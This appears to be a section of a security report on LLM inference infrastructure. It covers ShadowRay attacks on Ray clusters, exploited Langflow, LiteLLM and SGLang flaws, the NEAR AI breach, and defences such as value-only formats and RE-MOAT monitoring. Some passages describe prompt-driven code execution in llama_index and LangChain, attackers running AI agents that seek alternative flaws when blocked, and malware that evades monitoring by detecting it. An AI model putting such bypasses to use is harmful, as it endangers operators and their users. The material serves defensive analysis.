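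That attack hit a decoy with no customers, so it was only an attempted theft. Sysdig saw more serious attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that attacks on CVE-2026-33017 began within 20 hours of the advisory, again without public attack code, and that attackers took keys and credentials. The flaw's discoverer found it by studying the fix for an older flaw, and attackers could have done the same.

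An attack can even come before the CVE record. GajShield, a security vendor, reports that another company, Bitsight, observed a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) called RondoDox. On November 24, 2025, RondoDox began trying to exploit CVE-2025-62593, a flaw in the Ray framework, two days before the record was published. The flaw let a website reach Ray through a visitor's browser by DNS rebinding. Ray tried to block browsers by refusing any request whose sender gave a name beginning with "Mozilla". RondoDox's requests gave such a name, so the attack probably never worked, though a count of attempts would still include it.

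These cases show that an operator who installs updates once a month can be weeks too late. They don't establish a typical delay, because a security company has more reason to publish an attack that came within hours than to write about a decoy that nobody touched for six months.

### The ShadowRay attacks

Ray spreads Python programs over many machines, and operators use it to train and serve models. By default it requires no password, so anyone who can reach its job interface can submit a program for the cluster to run. This issue is CVE-2023-48022, which has a severity score of 9.8. According to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), Ray's makers dispute that it is a flaw because they intend Ray only for strictly controlled networks. They have issued no fix, although versions 2.52.0 and later let operators turn on a login token.

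The first wave of attacks on open Ray clusters ran from September 2023 to March 2024, according to De Yeager's *ShadowRay 2.0*, so it began about two months before the CVE record appeared. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported a second campaign, by attackers who called themselves IronErn440. They submitted jobs to open clusters and used Ray's own features for distributing work to spread from machine to machine. The malware then searched for more clusters automatically. FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) lists the results as cryptocurrency mining, data theft and floods of traffic against other people's websites.

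The attackers kept their malware on GitLab, a site for sharing code. Oligo reported them, and GitLab removed the account on November 5. By November 10, the attackers had opened new accounts on GitHub and were continuing their attacks.

This campaign is the strongest evidence of lasting harm to AI infrastructure, because cluster owners paid for computing that someone else used, and sites with no connection to Ray were attacked. But most of the details come from Oligo, and the other articles largely repeat its findings. These reports are better evidence that the campaign was real than of how many clusters it reached.

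The makers' position resembles the argument that old engines can keep using pickle because they run on private networks. It was defensible in 2023, but after two waves of attacks on clusters that were plainly not on controlled networks, it is hard to see why a login is still optional.

### Which flaws are in CISA's catalogue?

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. It adds a flaw when it has evidence of real attacks, and US federal agencies must then fix the flaw by a deadline. By late November 2026, the catalogue included several flaws in software that operators run around their models:

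| Software | What it does | Flaw | Added in 2026 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Builds AI agents | CVE-2026-33017 | March | After 1.8.2 |
| LiteLLM | Gateway | CVE-2026-42208 | May | 1.83.7 |
| LiteLLM | Gateway | CVE-2026-42271 | June | 1.83.7 |
| Langflow | Builds AI agents | CVE-2026-9198 | August | 1.10.1 |
| Ray | Spreads work over machines | CVE-2025-62593 | August | 2.52.0 |
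| LiteLLM | Gateway | CVE-2026-59822 | September | 1.84.0 |
| GPUStack | Runs models on a group of GPU machines | CVE-2026-102895 | November | 2.2.0 |

In August CISA also added a server-side request forgery flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing models. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA's September additions included a flaw in Starlette, the web library that LiteLLM uses.

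GPUStack is the closest of these to an inference service. *GPUStack < 2.2.0* (2026), an entry in a catalogue for security testers, describes an authentication bypass. Updating to 2.2.0 is not enough. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58658* (2026), versions up to 2.2.1 also let strangers read logs containing users' prompts and the model's answers, and a later code change fixed this.

The inference engines themselves were missing from 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* on November 24. The tracker, which copies CISA's catalogue and adds other exploited flaws, had 1,811 entries, but its list of suppliers did not include vLLM, SGLang, Ollama, NVIDIA or the makers of LMDeploy. One likely reason is that engines often sit behind gateways, which attackers reach first and which hold more valuable keys.

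Sysdig recorded an attack on one engine, LMDeploy. CISA's catalogue can be slow or incomplete. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA added the Ray browser flaw in August 2026. This was nine months after the first recorded attempts to exploit it. Federal agencies then got three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*.

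The ShadowRay flaw was still not in CISA's catalogue in May 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* includes a March 2024 assessment by CISA that lists only demonstration code for the flaw. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-48022* records that the security company VulnCheck had added it to a private catalogue of exploited flaws three days earlier. CISA's entries tell agencies what to do about each flaw, usually to apply the supplier's fix, so this one may be absent because Ray lacks a fix.

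A listing also gives little idea of how widely a flaw has been attacked. Help Net Security found no public details of the attacks on LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42271, so it is unclear how many organisations they hit.

### Old weaknesses, faster attackers

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers used tools that defenders had built to test their own systems. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attacks took down some services and breached some systems. They exploited no new weaknesses, but their speed, persistence and cost had changed.

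UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the attackers looked for systems open to the internet and tried weak passwords. They did not rely on new memory-corruption bugs, or even on known, unpatched flaws. The NCSC was describing organisations in general. If the same holds for inference services, these tools endanger an Ollama server with no password more than the next image-decoder flaw endangers a patched one behind a gateway.

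Other attackers do use flaws that are already public. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who went after more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly with an agent running on a DeepSeek model. When one target's restrictive settings, an ordinary precaution, blocked an attack on Langflow, the agent researched other flaws to try. Palo Alto Networks, the security company that reported the campaign, says the agent did hundreds of hours' worth of target selection in minutes.

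### Who collects the evidence

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell protection against attacks. Sysdig, for example, recommends detection rules that come with its own product. It published the times and addresses of the requests, so there is no reason to think it invented the attack. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which cases a company publishes, when it starts measuring the time to attack, and whether its headline figure counts open servers or vulnerable ones.

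CVSS severity scores can't correct for this because they don't measure attacks. Two flaws in NVIDIA's Triton scored 9.8, but the tracker listed no NVIDIA flaws. CISA's catalogue, meanwhile, included a flaw in the web server Apache Tomcat that scored only 7.5. Another score, EPSS, uses a model to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It puts the ShadowRay flaw at 92%, but it doesn't measure how many victims there have been.

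There is even less evidence about closed services. A scanner can't usually tell which engine a company runs behind its gateway, and a fault in a company's own code often gets no CVE number, so it can't appear in CISA's catalogue. Meta said it found no abuse of the flaw that exposed Meta AI users' prompts, but outsiders couldn't check this. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of some of their faults, mostly ones that users had already noticed. Users wouldn't notice an intruder quietly copying prompts, so the scarcity of published break-ins at closed services is only weak evidence that few have happened.

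## Do repairs hold, and which defences remove a whole class of fault?

Wang and colleagues found fixes for 300 (56.7%) of the 529 vulnerabilities they studied. Of those fixes, 24 (8%) were ineffective and led to 34 further vulnerabilities.

| Type of fault | Ineffective fixes | Further vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 11 | 16 |
| Injection of commands or code | 6 | 9 |
| Outsiders choosing an address or other resource | 4 | 6 |
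| Missing or faulty authorization | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The true share of bad fixes could be higher, because a bad fix goes unnoticed until someone bypasses it. The study's data end in October 2024, which left little time for people to test the newest fixes. However, bounty hunters have good reason to test old fixes, since bypassing one may earn them another payment.

One of the failures was in MLflow, where an attacker could delete files outside the intended directory. MLflow checked each path for characters that lead to a parent directory, but an attacker could get past the check by writing those characters as the numeric codes that web addresses allow. The developers changed the check, but the new version still decoded some paths twice and mishandled tabs and line breaks, so attackers could again disguise a path. MLflow was checking a different path from the one it used, much as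 a filter and a model can receive different pictures.

llama_index, a library that connects language models to outside data, had a component that ran Python code written by a model, so a malicious prompt could make it run harmful code. The developers blocked code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in names, but someone then found harmful code that needed no underscores. Python has so many ways to express the same action that a list of forbidden patterns was unlikely to work for long. Running the code in a sandbox would have limited the damage whatever the code looked like.

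In both cases, the developers blocked the known attack but kept the design that made it possible.

### SGLang's repeated repairs

SGLang has repeatedly needed repairs for unsafe deserialization. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) describes a case from September 2025 in the function that updates a model's weights, and the maintainers had not responded to the report. Two months later, Lumelsky wrote that they had acknowledged Oligo's separate findings about pickle but had made only incomplete fixes.

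On March 12, 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, published a note on three more cases. CVE-2026-3059 was in the part of SGLang that generates images and video, and CVE-2026-3060 was in a feature that runs a model's encoder separately. If an operator had turned on either feature, anyone who could reach its port could run code on the server. Orca Security scored both flaws 9.8. The third, CVE-2026-3989, was in a script for replaying records of crashes. OSV's *CVE-2026-3989* (2026) gives it a lower score, 7.8, because an attacker had to get someone to open a malicious file.

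Version 0.5.10 fixed all three flaws 24 days after the note appeared. One of the code changes, pull request 20904, used a *restricted unpickler*, which checks each function named in the data against a list before calling it.

In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported two more places where SGLang deserialized untrusted data. One was again in the image and video component, in a scheduler that accepted connections from any network by default. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described the same mistake in an optional backup system for mixture-of-experts models.

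Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more flaws. One of them, CVE-2026-15969, let an attacker bypass SafeUnpickler, a restricted unpickler, because its list of forbidden functions was incomplete. Another, CVE-2026-15976, came from a fallback that turned off PyTorch's restricted reader while loading weights.

CERT/CC knew of no patch for any of these ten later flaws when it published them, and could not get the maintainers to cooperate. The maintainers had started replacing pickle with msgpack, but in July the setting that makes SGLang use pickle for messages between its own processes was still on by default. CERT/CC advised operators to turn that setting off and block untrusted access to SGLang's ports.

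The public records don't clearly show which later versions are safe. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. Version 0.5.16 came out on July 25 (SGLang, 2026), but five days later CERT/CC wrote that no patch existed, so the listed range is weak evidence that 0.5.16 fixed the flaw. Operators of newer versions, including 0.5.23 from October 30, should check the code or ask the maintainers.

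In November 2026, an attacker used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, a company that offers private access to language models. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) does not give the flaw's CVE number. The attacker reached an internal system from one inference server and downloaded account details of about 100 users. The attacker also gained access to 18 agents on an older system, including their chat histories, and two customers' API keys were visible in logs.

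NEAR AI used *confidential computing*, in which hardware protects a program's memory from the machine's owner and other software on it. This did not help, because the attacker's code ran inside the protected program. On November 8, the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those customers sent in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read stored private conversations, and has since patched all its inference servers. Unlike the attack on Sysdig's decoy, this break-in through an inference engine harmed real customers.

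### Permitted lists, forbidden lists and safer formats

A restricted unpickler can have a list of forbidden functions or a list of permitted ones. A forbidden list has to include every function an attacker could misuse, among the thousands in Python and in all the packages on the server. Suppose there are 200 dangerous functions and the programmer has a 99% chance of remembering each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of a complete list is

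0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 13%

Installing another package can also make a complete list incomplete.

A permitted list is safer than a forbidden list because the unpickler rejects anything not on it. If a harmless type is left off, a legitimate message fails and someone reports the problem, whereas a dangerous function missing from a forbidden list causes no visible trouble until an attacker finds it. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes an unpickler for model checkpoints that permits only plain Python containers, numbers and the basic parts of PyTorch tensors. It is also called SafeUnpickler, so an operator can't tell from the name which kind of list a program uses.

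An allowlist can still permit too much. Keras, for example, trusted whole modules, including one with a function that turned off safe mode. Developers also have to use the restricted unpickler everywhere, because even a perfect allowlist in one part of SGLang would not have protected the schedulers and backup systems that called pickle directly.

A format such as msgpack or JSON avoids both problems because reading a message can't run code, even if the programmer forgets to check it. The program can still become unsafe if it later turns the values in the message into objects, as LangChain did.

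LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved key. The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability Exposes Secrets via Serialization Injection* (2025) explains that LangChain did not properly distinguish this mark from the same key in a user's data. If an attacker's text included the key, LangChain treated the text as one of its own objects when it reloaded the data. This is similar to a customer forging the chat marker for the operator's instructions. An attacker could steal secrets from the server's environment and possibly run code, in some cases by getting a language model to write the key in its response.

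Versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of LangChain's core package fixed CVE-2025-68664, a flaw with a severity score of 9.3, by letting programmers specify which classes the loader may create. By default, these versions also block one type of template and stop the loader from reading secrets automatically. LangChain's JavaScript version had a similar flaw, which its developers fixed separately.

### What each defence would have stopped

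Each defence in this table makes a risky assumption unnecessary, but an attacker may still be able to exploit another.

| Defence | Assumption it removes | Would have stopped | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats that hold only values | Everyone who sends data is honest | LMCache running code from strangers' messages | Ollama trusting a false tensor size |
| Message authentication (HMAC) | Strangers can't reach internal ports | Strangers sending pickled messages to TensorRT-LLM | An intruder on one machine attacking others that share its key |
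| Media decoders in a restricted process | Decoders have no exploitable bugs | An attacker taking over a vLLM server through its video decoder | OpenCV drawing a face incorrectly |
| Memory-safe languages | Programmers check every buffer correctly | OpenCV writing past the end of a bitmap's palette | vLLM running out of memory on a huge image |
| Authentication on by default | Only trusted programs can connect | Strangers submitting jobs to Ray clusters | LiteLLM users changing the gateway's configuration |
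| Ownership checks on every object | Callers ask only for what is theirs | Meta AI returning other people's prompts | Customers detecting one another's prompts by timing |
| A separate cache for each tenant | Response times reveal nothing private | Timing attacks between unrelated customers | OpenRouter's users sharing one provider account |
| Error messages without internal details | Callers can't use what an error reveals | vLLM revealing a memory address | The decoder overflow that the address helped to exploit |

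**Value-only formats** are the best remedy for hidden code, and their main drawback is the programming work they require. A new project can use them from the start. SGLang has to change many components that already depend on pickle, and an operator may have to run some parts with the old format during the change.

**Message authentication** is easier to add to existing software. Computing the code (an HMAC) that proves a short control message's origin takes a few microseconds, but large transfers take longer. At one gigabyte a second, four gigabytes of KV cache would take an extra four seconds. The operator also has to give every machine the secret key, protect it and replace it after a break-in. An intruder could still record a valid message and resend it, so each message also needs a number or timestamp that the receiver checks.

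HMAC makes sense for a project that can't remove pickle quickly. In a new project, it works best with a value-only format, because an attacker who stole the key could then send false messages but couldn't run code just by having a server read one.

**A restricted process for decoders** limits the damage from the memory faults that probably remain in a large image or video library. The engine starts a separate process with no network access, no API keys and a memory limit, and gives it one file at a time. If the file crashes the decoder, only that request fails. An attacker who takes over the decoder can't directly reach the model or other customers' conversations. The process might still hold another customer's pictures, so a careful operator would restart it between customers.

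The cost is mostly the time to start processes and copy pixels. For example, 32 video frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, take up

32 × 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 ≈ 199 million bytes

Copying the decoded pixels takes about 20 milliseconds at ten gigabytes a second. Shared memory could avoid the copy, but the engine itself would have to check the size of the decoded picture and make sure the decoder couldn't change the pixels after the check.

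**Memory-safe languages** prevent most out-of-bounds access by checking memory use when the programmer compiles the program or while it runs.

PyTorch's *SMG* describes Shepherd Model Gateway (SMG), which moves much of an engine's work into Rust, a fast memory-safe language. The gateway handles tokenization, chat history and calls to outside tools, and prepares images for the model. The engine receives the results and mainly does the arithmetic. SMG's developers rewrote major parts of Hugging Face's image-processing code and support eight families of vision models.

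They did this for speed, because Python normally lets only one thread in a process run Python code at a time, so tokenization could leave expensive GPUs idle. The developers compared two ways of sending work to the engine, gRPC and ordinary HTTP, in 1,082 pairs of tests with eight models. The two performed about the same with one request at a time. With 256 requests at once, gRPC gave about 8% more throughput, and with prompts of 7,800 tokens it gave 12.2% more. The largest gain was for one 70-billion-parameter model, which produced 1,150 tokens a second instead of 327.

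These tests measure the effect of the connection, so they don't show how much speed came from Rust. But they give operators little reason to fear that moving this work into a safer language will slow a service down. The developers report no security tests.

Moving image processing to Rust can also introduce a preprocessing mismatch if the Rust version resizes pictures differently from the original. An attacker who can reach the engine's gRPC port directly can bypass the gateway's checks, so that port still needs protection. Rust also has an "unsafe" mode, much like the Go package behind Ollama's memory leak.

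SGLang is making a similar change. Its *Environment Variables* page lists an optional Rust server and Rust threads that decode and resize images. Replacing the decoder seems worthwhile for common formats, but a library such as FFmpeg supports so many old and rare formats that isolating it is probably more practical than rewriting it.

**Authentication on by default** makes a server less convenient to use, but checking a key takes very little time. SGLang sets no administrator key by default, and its default address accepts connections from any network. One of the flaws CERT/CC reported in July, CVE-2026-15978, let a stranger copy all of a model's weights from a server with no API keys.

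Partial protection can be harmful too. In CVE-2026-15977, SGLang's information page revealed API keys and details of an encryption key file if the operator had set only the administrator key. An installer could avoid such combinations by creating every necessary key and refusing to open the server to other machines without them. SGLang already refuses to start if certain settings have invalid values. Refusing to start is better than silently ignoring a setting, as Keras did with safe mode for old files, because the operator learns about the problem before anyone can exploit it.

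**Ownership checks** need to happen on every request, including changes and deletions. Wang and colleagues describe a flaw in Lunary, a tool for managing language-model applications, that let a user in one organization edit another organization's prompts by changing an identifier. A separate flaw let people removed from an organization keep editing its prompts with their old login tokens.

The second flaw shows why the check has to use current membership. Looking this up in a database for every request takes time, so a service may cache the answer. If it caches the answer for 60 seconds, a former member can keep access for up to a minute, which is usually tolerable for editing prompts but perhaps not for reading medical records. The safest place for the check is the one function that fetches objects, so that a programmer adding a feature can't forget it.

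**Separate caches** can be expensive because many customers use the same opening text. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each stores 2,048 numbers for every token at two bytes per number. A prefix of 2,000 tokens then needs

2,000 × 32 × 2,048 × 2 ≈ 262 million bytes

If 100 customers use the same prefix, a shared cache stores it once. With separate caches, the engine has to compute it 100 times and store 100 copies, which take up about 26 gigabytes in total. A sensible compromise is to share only text that the operator has published, such as the standard instructions of a public assistant, and to cache everything after it separately for each customer. An attacker who sees a fast response then learns only that someone used the public assistant.

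**Plain error messages** barely slow a service but can make faults harder to diagnose. The usual solution is to give the caller a reference number and keep the details in a private log. Logs then need protection too, as NEAR AI's exposed API keys show. Plain messages remove clues that would help an attacker but leave the underlying fault in place, so they should never be the only repair.

These eight defences don't prevent logic bugs such as Anthropic's sampling fault, or the resizing attack on pictures.

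### Watching what a model does to the computer

Model-file scanners usually look for known signs of an attack. After researchers disclosed the Keras flaw CVE-2025-1550, one of Hugging Face's partners added detection rules that mentioned the flaw by number, but other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes running the model under supervision and watching its effects on the computer.

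They argue that this suits models better than ordinary programs. A text editor, a browser and a game have good reasons to do very different things, so it is hard to define harmless behaviour in advance. Models in the same framework behave much more alike. For example, a model loaded from a local file shouldn't need to contact a remote server.

Their general design is called MOAT, and RE-MOAT is a working version for Linux. It watches *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. The details of a call matter, because it's normal to read the model's own file but not the computer's password file, and the same call can create either a harmless thread or a whole new process.

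To establish what was normal, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked each new kind of action by hand before permitting it. They made separate lists of permitted actions for loading a model and for using it, because a model may need to open a file during loading but not afterwards. Five lists covered loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and inference in TensorFlow. Each list had between 4 and 21 entries, and the five together had only 27 different entries.

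To test a model, RE-MOAT loads the framework and prepares the hardware, then turns on monitoring just before the model loads or runs, so that ordinary start-up activity doesn't cause false alarms. The monitor is outside the framework, so an attacker can't turn it off by calling a Keras function, which is how the attack on safe mode worked. RE-MOAT records anything the model does that isn't on the list.

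The researchers tested it with these attacks and models:

| Test material | Number |
|---|---|
| Attacks based on eight public CVEs | 23 |
| Attacks based on a flaw that was not yet public | 4 |
| Attacks from another research project | 4 |
| Models from Hugging Face | 77,974 |
| Models from an earlier study, for comparison with other tools | 334 |

RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks. The paper reports no false alarms in its introduction but a "close-to-zero" rate in its abstract. PickleBall, a tool that restricts what pickle files can do while loading, had a false-alarm rate above 20% in earlier tests.

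This is a strong result, but 31 attacks are too few to show that the method misses almost nothing. If it missed 9% of attacks, it would still have about a 5% chance of detecting 31 in a row (0.91<sup>31</sup> ≈ 0.05). That calculation treats the attacks as a random sample, though several came from the same flaws and future attackers will know how the monitor works.

On a laptop without GPU computing, preparation took 0.1 to 2.3 seconds on average, depending on the framework and the stage. Monitoring added between 0.001 and 3.2 seconds. The delay during loading grew roughly in line with the model's size, because larger files need more system calls. Size had little effect on the delay during inference, because multiplying matrices doesn't require system calls. These delays are acceptable for checking a model before installation. The researchers recommend a faster monitoring method for a live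 service, because theirs pauses the program at every system call.

A test before installation shows only what the model does during that test. An attacker could write code that waits for a certain date or checks whether anyone is monitoring it. Continuous monitoring would make such tricks less useful.

RE-MOAT is also designed to detect only attacks on the computer. The altered models that copied one user's answer to another worked entirely through ordinary arithmetic, so their system calls would probably look normal. Operators who share a model among customers therefore still need to check that its operations keep requests separate. An ordinary scanner remains useful because it can reject known attacks with little computation before anyone runs the file.

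### Repairing faults as fast as people find them

Automatic tools have trouble finding some of these faults in the code itself. *Taint analysis* traces data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a dangerous function, such as one that runs commands. Wang and colleagues explain that its usual rules work poorly for model files, because programs fetch them from many places and the rules don't treat them as untrusted. A tool may therefore miss a case where a stranger controls a pickle file, even if its rules mark pickle as dangerous.

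AI models have greatly increased the number of flaws that people report, and developers can also use them to make repairs. The SGLang project offers long-term contributors sponsored access to coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, so some of its repairs are probably AI-assisted. However, the project doesn't identify any or report how well they worked.

SGLang released new versions often enough that it could have delivered repairs quickly. It issued 13 numbered versions in the 208 days after 0.5.10, or about one every 16 days. The bigger obstacle was that CERT/CC had trouble getting an answer from the maintainers, and faster coding would not have solved that. An agent could search the whole project for unsafe deserialization, write the replacement and test it, but a maintainer would still have to read the report and decide to accept the change.

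The agent's instructions also matter. If a maintainer asks only for a fix to a reported attack, the agent may block that attack and leave the same fault elsewhere, as human programmers often have. A better request would be to find every place where the engine deserializes network data, remove pickle from all of them, and add a test that rejects any new use of pickle. Such a test is simple enough to run on every code change and could have flagged the SGLang scheduler that the March repairs missed.
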